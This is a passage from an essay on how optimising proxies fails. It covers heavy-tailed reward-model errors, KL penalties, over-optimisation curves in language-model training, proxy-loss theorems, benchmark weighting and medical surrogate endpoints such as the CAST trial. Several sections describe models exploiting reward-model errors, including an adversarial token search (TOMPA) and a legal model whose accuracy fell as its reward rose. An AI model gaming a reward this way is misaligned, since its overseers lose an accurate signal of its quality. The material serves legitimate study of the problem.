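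Majka and El-Mhamdi reach a more reassuring result for light tails, but only when values and errors are jointly normal. In that case, as long as V varies more than the error, dependence affects only how quickly the average true value rises. This condition guarantees that S and V are positively correlated, which is enough for the fund under joint normality.

The main objection to the whole approach is that independent errors are implausible, because scores usually fail for a reason. A reviewer may judge ordinary applications well but be fooled by skilled fraud, and a reward model may be accurate on familiar answers but badly wrong on strange ones. Kwa and colleagues accept that independence "seems to be violated in practice", but reply that their main results on heavy tails don't assume it. They add that the obvious ways of relaxing it in their light-tailed results lead to false statements,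 as the middle-band example shows. El-Mhamdi and Hoang likewise concede that their theorems for independent errors probably don't cover algorithms that change their surroundings.

The objection seems right to me as far as the good news is concerned, but it does little to weaken the bad news.

The assumption that a proxy's errors are independent of welfare is favourable, because it rules out results worse than a random draw. Even under this assumption, heavy-tailed errors can wipe out the gain from choosing by the proxy.

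A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how dependent errors might arise. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The designers test 100,000 settings of the algorithm on a model that underestimates this drift. Across the settings, the proxy and true satisfaction correlate at 0.8. The setting with the highest proxy score delivers a true satisfaction of 986, while the best available setting delivers 56,539. The simulation is a toy model, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't offer it as evidence about real platforms.

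### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

The usual KL penalty in language-model training can fail completely when the reward model's scores have a heavy tail, as Kwa and colleagues proved.

Suppose the chance that one of the starting model's answers scores above t is 1/t³. An answer scoring above a million then turns up once in 10¹⁸ attempts. A new policy could give such an answer once in 10,000 attempts and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would be at least 100 higher, but its KL divergence from the starting model would be only about 0.003. Choosing ever rarer and more extreme answers can make the average score arbitrarily high while making the KL divergence arbitrarily small. If the extreme scores are errors, true value hardly changes. The policy in this example has a χ² divergence of about ten billion, so a χ² penalty would rule it out.

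This trick is impossible with light tails, because a small KL divergence allows only a small change in the average score. If the error is also independent of V, and V has no upper limit, the best policy's true value grows without bound as the developers relax the penalty.

The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on the details of training, and that ordinary training may well increase the score and the divergence together. They consider failure likely when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target. A policy can then make its exploits more extreme only by using them less often or by lowering the true quality of its answers, and once the average score is high, lowering quality raises the score much more.

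They also measured the tails of two real reward models' score distributions. Starling 7B-alpha's scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, as did a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model's scores on random strings of tokens. Starling's scores on 30,000 random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

Random samples provide little evidence about events as rare as those in the theorem, so the researchers also searched for strings that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring string they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own texts, and the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to produce it. A policy that used this string 1 per cent of the time would gain about 0.02 points of reward at a KL divergence of 13.35. That is a very small gain for such a large divergence, but the search covered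 only a tiny part of the possible strings. The researchers also measured scores rather than errors, although a light-tailed score with a heavy-tailed error would be unusual.

Newer work suggests that the reassuring result is less general than it seemed. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree that widely used open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But they also describe an attack, TOMPA, that searches directly over tokens and finds nonsensical text with abnormally high rewards. A reward model whose scores look light-tailed on typical answers can therefore still give extreme scores to rare ones.

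To test how heavy tails affect training, Zhang and colleagues created them by raising each proxy reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these rewards and scored it with a stronger reward model. Under a KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed, but they rose and levelled off under penalties from the Rényi family, which penalise large increases in the probability of rare answers more heavily than KL does.

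The powers left the order of the answers unchanged, so someone choosing the best of several answers would have made the same choices before and after. The collapse came from training on averages, which a few stretched scores can dominate. Kwa and colleagues mention that limiting the scores to a fixed range would remove the heavy tail, but they warn that this backfires when true value is itself heavy-tailed. For example, capped rewards would penalise a trading program no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

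### Curves that rise and then fall

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed reward model in place of human judgement, trained proxies on its preferences, and then optimised against the proxies. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), true reward first rose like the square root of the KL divergence, then stalled or fell beyond some point.

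We would expect the rise if scores are normally distributed, because choosing the best of N answers has a KL divergence of about ln N − 1, and the highest of N normal draws grows roughly as √(2 ln N). The fall is harder to explain if reward models have light tails. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that errors depend on true value, because answers that exploit a proxy's mistakes often have features people dislike. They also acknowledge that the reward models in the 2022 study may have had heavier tails than the open ones they measured.

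Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the stand-in for true reward and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true reward each proxy could deliver. This peak grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest form of this law, this 500-fold increase in data raises the peak by only about 40 per cent. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The practical advice is to let the model's distance from its starting point grow no faster than the logarithm of the amount of data.

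Tests with checkable answers give more direct evidence, because they don't need a second reward model as the judge. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) used reward models to choose among up to 1,024 answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions. As the number of answers grew, accuracy typically rose at first and then declined, while the proxy reward kept increasing. They also estimated the shape of the upper tail of scores for 500 prompts from a separate set and found wide variation, so a single level of caution is unlikely to suit every prompt. Unlike the heavy tails discussed so far, their "heavy tail" means that many answers score close to a fixed maximum.

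A proxy's accuracy on a fixed data set doesn't show how far it can be optimised before the outcome it stands for starts to get worse. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories under two kinds of judge, one that reasoned before giving its verdict and one that answered at once. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter reference judge on existing stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the models trained by the quick judges reached a higher peak in the reference judge's ratings.

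In one run with a reasoning judge, the writer's rating rose to 803 on the Elo scale used in chess, then fell to 501. Larger writers peaked sooner under these judges, at about step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter model and step 320 for the 4-billion one. That fits the idea that a stronger optimiser finds a proxy's weaknesses faster, though Raychev and colleagues did not establish the cause. The reference judge is itself a quick judge from the same model family, so it may favour writers trained with similar judges. When a different model compared the two groups' best stories, the quick judges' writers won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to a tie to confirm their advantage.

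KL divergence can also be a poor warning signal in practice. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained to answer legal questions. Between training steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01. The test sample was small, but accuracy kept falling. By the end of training, it had dropped 43 percentage points on a larger set of 320 questions, and the model's answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

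## When acting on the proxy breaks its link with welfare

Training changed the model's legal answers by making them longer, whereas the fund has so far chosen from a fixed list of projects, and choosing project D leaves D as it was. But a fund that tells applicants how it will score them changes the projects it receives, and a government that sets out to raise GDP changes the economy. A proxy can then fail even if its errors were small in every population anyone had measured. Raising the score may take resources away from something the score omits, or the action that raises the score may harm welfare in another way.

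### Taking resources from what the score omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. A person gives a machine a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world to raise the proxy.

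If this process settles, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled. This argument holds even if the proxy perfectly measures the attributes it counts.

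Their example is a system that recommends content. True value, V, is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The best system has 5 of each, so V = 20. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, maximizing it brings those two to 7.07 each and the others to zero, so V is 14.1. Maximizing a proxy with one attribute gives a V of 10, and maximizing one with three gives 17.3. Including more attributes limits the damage, but a platform that started with a V of 18 would end up worse off with any of these proxies.

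In other cases the damage has no such limit. In Neth's example with the constraint 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, maximising happiness alone drove beauty to its floor of zero and left V at 4.25. If beauty could fall to −10, happiness would rise by only 0.07 and V would end at about −5.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this happens generally under a condition called compactness. For any proxy that omits an attribute and any value of V, however low, V eventually falls to that value or below it if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

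A high correlation between a proxy and welfare doesn't ensure that the proxy will still track welfare once someone acts on it. Suppose welfare, V, is the sum of happiness and beauty, and a survey covers towns that differ in wealth but always have equal amounts of each. Across those towns V is exactly twice happiness, so the correlation ρ between them is 1. A town that then sets out to maximise happiness stops dividing its resources as the surveyed towns did, and the survey contains no information about what will happen to V.

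### When maximising the proxy does harm

Suppose a town starts with three units of each good, so V = 6. It has some spare resources, and if it uses those first, happiness rises to 3.58 at no cost to beauty. From then on it must give up beauty:

| Happiness | Beauty | V | Beauty lost per further unit of happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 | 1.5 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 | 4 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 | 9 |
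| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 19 |

At its peak, V is within 0.06 of the best possible value, 6.64. All the net harm comes from gaining the last quarter-unit of happiness, which requires giving up two units of beauty. A town that starts with two units of each good (V = 4) can raise happiness to 4 before it has to give up anything, which brings V to 6. V then loses most of that gain but still ends 0.25 above its starting value.

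Compactness is too weak to distinguish these two towns, which is one of Neth's objections to it. The condition is that for every level of V, the states that are affordable and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either unaffordable or bad. The definition doesn't involve the floors, and in the happiness example it holds wherever the town starts. But the theorem predicts harm only if the floors are low enough, and for the second town the floor at zero prevents that harm.

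The condition is also too strong, because it rules out every utility function with a lower limit. If utility can't fall below some value, every feasible state is at least that good, and the feasible states extend without end as attributes fall. Neth shows that using an S-shaped curve to rescale V to between 0 and 1 doesn't remove the problem. The order of the states is unchanged, so the best state still has both goods and maximising happiness still leads to the corner. Since the condition stops applying after this rescaling but the problem remains, it can't be the real explanation.

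Neth proposes two replacements:

- Minimal Balance holds if every best affordable state has some omitted feature above its floor.
- Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is above its floor today, and every affordable state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's.

Maximising the proxy pushes all omitted features to their floors. Under Minimal Balance, the result is therefore worse than the best possible state, so the ideal proxy loss is positive (2.39 in the example). Under Actual Balance, the result is worse than the status quo, so the actual proxy loss is positive. Actual Balance holds for the town that starts at 6 but fails for the town that starts at 4, because the best state without beauty is worth 4.25.

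Actual Balance and Minimal Balance also require less information from V than Compactness does. Adding a constant to V or multiplying it by a positive number preserves Compactness, but some other increasing transformations do not. Any strictly increasing transformation preserves Actual Balance, so that condition requires only a ranking of states. Minimal Balance requires only the set of best states. Someone who doubts that welfare has a meaningful unit can still use both balance conditions.

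Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. Once we know the omitted features will reach their floors, saying such states are worse than today's is nearly the same as saying the proxy will do harm. Its value is practical, because people can use it to decide what to ask before they start. In Neth's example, a university department maximises its number of publications. The department should ask whether any number of papers could make up for their having no significance. If not, it shouldn't maximise the number without limit.

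A more serious limitation is that these results describe the end of the process. Neth acknowledges that they don't show how soon the harm begins. They also depend on the measured and omitted goods competing for resources. If a vaccination programme improves school attendance as well as health, a government that counts only health has no reason to cut attendance, and attendance rises along with health.

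### Changing the proxy or stopping early

One response is to get a better measure, even if that means giving up some value. By Neth's ideal proxy loss, the town should give up as much as 2.39 units of value to discover and maximise V instead of happiness. This figure assumes that the town would otherwise maximise happiness to the end. If the town that starts at 6 could stop at the peak, a perfect measure would add only 0.06 units.

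Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding the omitted attributes constant. The machine could then raise the proxy only by using spare resources or by trading the measured attributes against one another, so any rise in a suitable proxy would also raise V. In the happiness example, this rule stops each town at exactly the right point. The rule is hard to apply because the list of omitted attributes is long, and often they were omitted because nobody can measure them. The penalties for moving away from a reference policy do this more crudely, by discouraging change in general.

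Another suggestion is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra utility from a small increase in it, divided by the extra resources the increase uses. In the recommendation example, the scarcest attribute has the highest sensitivity. If the proxy always contains the most sensitive attributes and the machine wastes nothing, small steps are guaranteed to raise V. If the proxy always contains the most sensitive and least sensitive attributes, and the machine does not change the others, the process ends at the best possible state.

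The assumption about waste is essential because a wasteful machine might ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. With such a machine, the best result the user can guarantee is zero, by switching it off at once. Neth's main objection is that people use a proxy because they lack the knowledge this method needs. Every attribute may have to enter the proxy at some point, so all of them must be measurable, and calculating sensitivities requires V. With only two attributes, the proxy that reaches the best state would contain both from the start.

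Stopping early requires less, because the user only has to notice when things start getting worse and stop. Neth thinks this is plausible for public policy, but points out that the effects may arrive late and that V may fall for unrelated reasons. Delay can erase the whole gain. If the town that starts at 6 notices a problem only when V drops below its starting level, it will already have given up a unit of beauty for no net gain.

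Using several proxies at once can help too, though it doesn't protect anything that all of them omit.

### Weights for people who respond to them

Neth's results concern unlimited maximisation. Most people who respond to a measure stop earlier, because raising the score takes effort. The designer can also decide how strongly to reward each part of the score. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) works out the best weights for AI benchmarks, the sets of test questions developers use to compare their models. It adapts a model that economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom built in 1991 for employees with several tasks.

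A designer publishes a weighted sum of scores on the test items. A laboratory then spends effort on whatever raises that sum, and it dislikes risk. For a single item, the weight that produces the most welfare after costs is

weight = welfare value × improvability / (improvability + risk aversion × variance)

Noise in an item's score justifies a lower weight even if the item matters a great deal. Improvability is how much the score rises per unit of weight. An item worth 1 with an improvability of 4 should get a weight of 0.8 if risk aversion times the variance of the noise is 1, and only 0.5 if that product is 4. In the noisier case, a full weight of 1 would produce no net benefit, because the effort and risk would offset the entire gain.

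The version with many items also covers diversion of effort. Suppose two items are equally valuable but the designer can score only one, which has an improvability of 4 and a noise term of 1. If the items are unrelated, the best weight on the scored item is 0.8. If each unit of weight raises the scored item by 4 but lowers the unscored one by 3, the best weight drops to (4 − 3)/(4 + 1), or 0.2. If each unit lowers the unscored item by 5, the designer does best not to reward the scored item.

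An item with no value of its own can also deserve weight. Suppose a valuable item and a worthless one both have an improvability of 4, and anything that raises one by 4 raises the other by 3. With noise terms of 4 for the valuable item and 0.5 for the worthless one, the formula gives them weights of 0.33 and 0.44. The worthless item is the better target because the laboratory can't easily raise it without also doing something useful.

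Haupt and colleagues then audited the items in OLMES, a collection of standard multiple-choice benchmarks. To estimate welfare, they used a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they wanted AI to take over or help with. A language model matched the benchmark items to kinds of work. Activities that workers welcomed AI both taking over and helping with received only 6 per cent of the weight in this matching, while activities where they wanted little or no AI received 27 to 29 per cent. In a sample of 317 items, each of the 52 mathematics items did worse on welfare than at least one general-knowledge item.

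The other two quantities also varied widely. Training on example answers was the most efficient way to improve half the items, reinforcement learning for about a third, and more pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) for 14 per cent. After adjustment for difficulty, scores on one benchmark of sentence completions were about three times as noisy as those on a broad test of knowledge. Weighting all items equally ignores these differences and encourages laboratories to work on whatever takes the fewest resources to improve.

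The audit is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a judgment of mathematics. Its welfare measure covers only workers' wishes, so an item that helped science or consumers would get no credit for doing so. The estimates of cost and noise come from models with 4 billion and 410 million parameters, far smaller than the leading models, and the paper does not calculate a full set of best weights.

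### A better score and more deaths

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress these beats, reasonably assuming that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that assumption. The researchers enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. They stopped using two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on these two drugs (8.3 per cent) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent) (Journal Watch, 1991). This is about one additional death for every 21 patients treated.

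*Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) breaks the deaths down by cause:

| Cause of death | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac causes | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The largest excess was in deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The investigators didn't know why. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* quotes a 3.6-fold risk of arrhythmic death and a 2.5-fold risk of death overall, but the final counts give 2.6 and 2.4.

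CAST is consistent with the original observation that patients with more extra beats can be at greater risk, so a doctor deciding whom to watch closely should still count the beats. But suppressing a patient's extra beats may not reduce their risk to that of a patient who has few without treatment.

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named the general problem the surrogate paradox. In medicine, a surrogate is a quick measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. The paradox occurs when a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. One possible reason is that the treatment also does harm that doesn't act through the surrogate. If a treatment raises the surrogate by 10 points, and each of those points adds half a point of welfare, welfare rises by 5 points. A side effect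 that reduces welfare by 8 points turns that gain into a net loss of 3.

A proxy can also mislead when it shares a cause with welfare. People with more free time use a website more this week and are more likely to still be using it next year. This week's use then correlates with next year's, even if nothing that raises the first affects the second. In such cases, according to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), estimates based on the short-term outcome overstate the long-term benefit. A small direct harm to the long-term outcome is then enough to make the true effect negative.

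### Prentice's criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice had already proposed a strict definition, two years before the final CAST results. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, requires that a test for any effect of treatment on the surrogate also be a valid test for any effect on the true outcome. In practice this means that once we know a patient's history on the surrogate, learning which treatment they received tells us nothing more about their risk:

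risk given surrogate and treatment = risk given surrogate

The surrogate must also predict the outcome, or a useless measurement could qualify as a surrogate. For extra heartbeats to qualify in CAST, patients with the same record of extra beats would have to have died at the same rate on the drug as on placebo.

Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a suitable surrogate for heart disease when doctors compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking could be a surrogate for lung cancer when comparing educational programmes, but it would be useless for comparing drugs meant to prevent lung cancer in people who smoke.

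Even a sensible proxy may have trouble satisfying the criterion. Prentice discusses whether cases of advanced breast cancer could stand in for deaths in studies of screening. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out carry almost no risk of death, but narrow enough that, after an advanced diagnosis, a woman's risk of death no longer depends on whether she was screened.

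Comparing average scores can mislead even when the criterion is satisfied, for the same reason that the fund misjudged the gamble between projects B and E. Suppose welfare depends on the score alone, and people with scores of 0, 1 and 3 have welfare of 0, 10 and 11. Without treatment, everybody scores 1. With treatment, half of them score 0 and half score 3. The average score rises from 1 to 1.5, but average welfare falls from 10 to 5.5. The treatment has no side effects, but the people whose scores rose gained only 1 unit of welfare each, while the others lost 10. Converting each person's score into welfare before averaging would avoid this mistake.

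### Predicting long-term outcomes from short experiments

The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang built this conversion into a method called the surrogate index. An analyst first uses past data to predict the long-term outcome from many short-term outcomes and people's background characteristics. The analyst then runs a short experiment, predicts the long-term outcome for each participant, and compares the average prediction between the treatment and control groups. In the example above, the index would give 5.5 and 10, which lead to the right answer.

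*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions behind the method. Treatment must be as good as randomly assigned within the experiment. Once the short-term outcomes and background characteristics are known, treatment must not help predict the long-term outcome, which is Prentice's condition again. And the relation between short-term and long-term outcomes must be the same in the past data as in the experiment. Including more short-term outcomes makes Prentice's condition more believable, because together they will capture more of the treatment's effects.

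Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, tested a simple surrogate index on randomised experiments with Netflix's personalisation algorithms, covering 1,098 treatment groups. They predicted each person's average daily outcome over 63 days from the first 14 days of the same outcome, and checked whether this led to the same decision as waiting the full 63 days. The two methods gave the same statistical conclusion about 95 per cent of the time.

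This figure makes the index look better than it is. About 79 per cent of the treatments had no statistically significant effect at 63 days, so always predicting "no clear effect" would have been right 79 per cent of the time. The decisions to launch are more informative. Of the treatments that would have been launched on the basis of the index, 79 per cent had a significant positive effect at 63 days and none had a significant negative effect. Launching on the basis of the index would have included 65 per cent of the treatments that would have been launched on the basis of the 63-day measurement.

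Missing a third of the good treatments may be acceptable. Netflix would need to run about 50% more experiments to make up for it, but cutting each test from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many. This assumes that extra experiments take few resources and test equally good ideas.

The test was also easy. The first 14 days, which were used to make the prediction, account for more than a fifth of the 63-day average it was checked against. The index also only had to predict later values of the same quantity, whereas CAST's doctors had hoped to predict death from heartbeats.

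*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared a surrogate index with a cruder proxy, early revenue, for choosing discounts for *Boston Globe* subscribers. After the first month, estimates from the index became indistinguishable from the effect on actual 18-month revenue. Choosing discounts by revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the newspaper's existing policy. A discount cuts revenue immediately and pays off only if the subscriber stays, so early revenue is a poor guide unless it is used to forecast long-term revenue.

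### When short and long experiments disagree

Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report what 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities had learned from such experiments. Most of them thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. Microsoft's researchers had found no experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. Many of the specialists also found it hard to improve on the simplest proxy, the early value of the long-term outcome itself.

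The exceptions mostly involve something that the short-term measure omits:

- Facebook stopped using some signals of content quality for a random group of users, chiefly those that detect clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After a month these users were more active by most measures. After two years they were less active.
- YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.
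- Bing deliberately made its search results worse. Users put more effort into refining their searches, then came back less often as they lost confidence.

These cases resemble the diversion of resources in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because clickbait raises this month's activity by using up users' trust, which no short-term measure includes. The cases also show a danger in stopping early, since a company that ended every change as soon as its main measure fell would have abandoned YouTube's improvement.

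Sigerson and colleagues admit that systematic public evidence on reversals is scarce, because long experiments are expensive and companies tend to reserve them for their most important changes. Companies also end obviously harmful experiments early, so there is less evidence about how well proxies predict harm. Above all, the long-term outcomes in these studies are revenue and continued use, so the studies can show that two weeks of viewing predicts two months of viewing, but not that either makes people's lives better.

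### The correlation across treatment effects

To choose among interventions, the fund needs to know how well an intervention's effect on the score predicts its effect on true value. It should record both effects for each past intervention and correlate them across interventions. Medical researchers call this trial-level surrogacy. This correlation can be low or negative even when the correlation between the score and true value across people is high.

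The earlier formulas still apply if they use the interventions' effects on the score and on welfare instead of the levels of each. Suppose the fund chooses among ten interventions whose effects on welfare are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the score and welfare have a correlation of 0.8 across people, the fund might use that figure and expect to gain 24.6 points over a random choice by picking the intervention that raises the score most. But if the correlation across treatment effects is 0.3, the expected gain is 9.2 points.

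A perfect correlation between effects on the score and effects on welfare is enough to rank interventions, but not to decide whether to intervene at all. If every drug in a class lowers patients' welfare by 5 points through the same side effect, a drug that raises it by 3 points through the score leaves patients 2 points worse off than no treatment. So the fund also needs to know how interventions that leave the score unchanged affect welfare on average. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes a worse case, in which a cancer treatment's lethal side effects grow in proportion to its benefit, so improving the surrogate might not improve survival.

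Small experiments can give misleading estimates of the correlation between effects on the proxy and effects on welfare. By chance, one group will contain more people with high proxy scores, and if scores and welfare correlate across people, that group will also tend to have higher welfare. Sigerson and colleagues note that, for this reason, measured "effects" are strongly related even when people are randomly reshuffled into groups and no group is treated. Suppose the correlation across people is 0.8 and the true effects are uncorrelated. If chance differences have the same variance as the true effects, the measured effects will correlate at 0.4. If chance differences have nine times the variance, the measured effects will correlate at 0.72, close to the correlation across people.

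Larger experiments reduce this problem. Another solution is to split each experiment's participants at random into two halves and estimate the effect on the score in one half and on welfare in the other. The chance differences are then independent, so they no longer create a correlation where none exists, though they still make the measured correlation weaker than the true one.

A company with enough experiments can build its proxy directly from treatment effects. Netflix did this by combining several short-term measures, according to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025). The new proxy did better than the company's existing measure on 123 past experiments, chosen because they resembled the future ones it was meant to guide. Netflix adopted it and had calculated it for 257 tests by the time of the paper. This method needs at least as many experiments as the proxy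 has components, and many other companies have too few long ones.

When a new trial will measure only the surrogate, analysts can estimate how likely the paradox is. Hsiao, Tian and Parast do this in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025), starting from one earlier study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. They let the relation between the two drift from what that study found and calculate how often the treatment would be harmful. In *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026), Hsiao and Parast extend the method to several earlier studies. The estimate depends on how much drift the analyst allows, so it is best to repeat the calculation with several amounts.

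A correlation across the effects of past treatments may not hold for a new kind of treatment. Most of Sigerson's specialists thought that a proxy learned from experiments with notifications could badly mislead a company that was changing how it ranks content. One of them gave an example of how the correlation can fail even within a single kind of treatment. Suppose that in past experiments, changes that brought more users back on day 7 also brought more back on day 60. A team could then send everyone a notification every seven days. Day-7 visits would rise, but day-60 visits might not, because the earlier changes worked by making the product better and the notification doesn't.

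## From errors in valuations to errors in welfare estimates

So far, one score has covered all the fund's projects. Many decisions instead combine valuations made by or for different people, such as reviewers' grades for applications or survey respondents' ratings of their own lives. Somebody then uses these valuations to allocate goods or tasks and adds them up to estimate total welfare. Both steps can go wrong even if the valuations rank every option correctly for every person.

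### Shift, scale and noise

A simple model of one person's valuation of one option is

S = shift + scale × V + noise

Someone with a shift of 10 rates everything 10 points too high, and someone with a scale of 3 exaggerates every difference threefold. Shift and scale stay the same across all of a person's valuations but may differ between people. Noise varies from option to option and averages zero.

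In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) measured all three in a survey of 3,358 people online. Respondents rated aspects of their lives from 0 to 100 and answered calibration questions that should have the same answer for everybody, such as how dark a circle is. If one person's calibration answers are generally higher or more spread out than another's, the two are using the numbers differently. Shifts had a standard deviation of about 8 points. Scales averaged 1 and lay between 0.4 and 1.6 for 95 per cent of people. Demographic variables explained only 7 per cent of the variance in shifts and 14 per cent of the variance in scales, so an analyst can't remove these differences by adjusting for age or income.

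*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that averaged yes-or-no verdicts take the same form. Suppose a language model accepts 90 per cent of good answers and rejects 80 per cent of bad ones. The share it accepts is 20 per cent plus 0.7 times the true share of good answers. If half the answers are good, it accepts 55 per cent. A rise of 10 percentage points in the true share raises the accepted share by only 7.

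The three errors have different consequences:

| Error | One person's ranking | Allocation with one item each | Allocation with any number of items each | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | Unchanged | Unchanged | Can change | Off by the shifts it includes |
| Scale (positive) | Unchanged | Can change | Can change | Each person's part is multiplied |
| Noise | Can change | Can change | Can change | Right on average for a fixed allocation, too high for one chosen by the scores |

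### Ann and Ben

Ann and Ben must each do one of two tasks. The true values are:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 4 |
| Ben | 8 | 5 |

Giving task 1 to Ann and task 2 to Ben yields 15, while the reverse yields 12. If we add 10 to each of Ben's scores, they become 18 and 15, and the two assignments score 25 and 22. The choice is still right, but the estimated total is 10 too high.

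If we triple Ben's scores instead, they become 24 and 15. The right assignment then scores 25 and the wrong one 28, so we would choose the wrong one by score. True welfare falls to 12 while the estimate rises to 28.

The assignment depends on how much each person gains from doing task 1 instead of task 2. Ann gains 6 and Ben gains 3, so Ann should do task 1, but tripling Ben's scores raises his gain to 9. The choice switches when Ben's scale is more than twice Ann's. For two people drawn at random from the distribution that Benjamin and colleagues estimated, that would happen about 7 per cent of the time.

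Ben's and Ann's scores each correlate perfectly with their own true values throughout. Any two points on a rising line correlate perfectly, but a hundred tasks would give the same result, because shifting the scores or multiplying them by a positive number keeps the points on a rising line. Pooling all four valuations doesn't distinguish the harmless error from the harmful one either. The pooled correlation is 0.35 after the shift, which does no harm to the choice, and 0.36 after the tripling, which leads to the worst possible assignment.

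### When shifts cancel

Ben's shift doesn't affect the assignment because he gets exactly one task either way. Both totals include the extra 10 points once, so the difference between them stays the same. Such a shift cancels whenever each person receives the same number of items in every allocation being compared. An error that everyone makes about one task, such as overrating task 1 by 5 points, also cancels if somebody does that task in every allocation.

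Shifts no longer cancel when the number of items each person gets can vary. Suppose one person may do both tasks and the values add up. The best allocation is still worth 15, but with 10 added to each of his values, Ben outscores Ann on both tasks, so he gets both. True welfare is then 13 and the estimate is 33.

The same thing can happen when a task can be left undone. Suppose each person can do at most one task, and leaving a task undone frees resources worth 6 points. The best choice is then to give task 1 to Ann and drop task 2, for a total of 16. Ben's inflated score of 15 for task 2 makes giving it to him look better than dropping it, and the actual total falls to 15.

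Charities have this problem when they compare saving lives with improving them. Kaiser (2026), commenting on the paper by Benjamin and colleagues, points out that such comparisons require a neutral point on the well-being scale, the rating at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. If someone's well-being is 60, an extra year of life is worth 40 points when the neutral point is 20, but only 10 when it is 50. Raising that person from 60 to 70 for a year is worth 10 points with either neutral point.

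### Putting people on a common scale

If everyone's scores are too large by the same factor, the estimated total is too large by that factor, but the best allocation is unchanged. Choosing the allocation with the highest total therefore requires only that a point mean the same amount of welfare for each person and, if the number of items can vary, that the scores share a common zero. Social-choice theorists call the first requirement unit comparability.

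One popular remedy is to standardise each person's scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (2022) found in simulations that this made the ranking of papers considerably more accurate, even though each reviewer had scored only three papers. Standardising suits peer review fairly well, because reviewers who receive papers at random should see similar quality on average.

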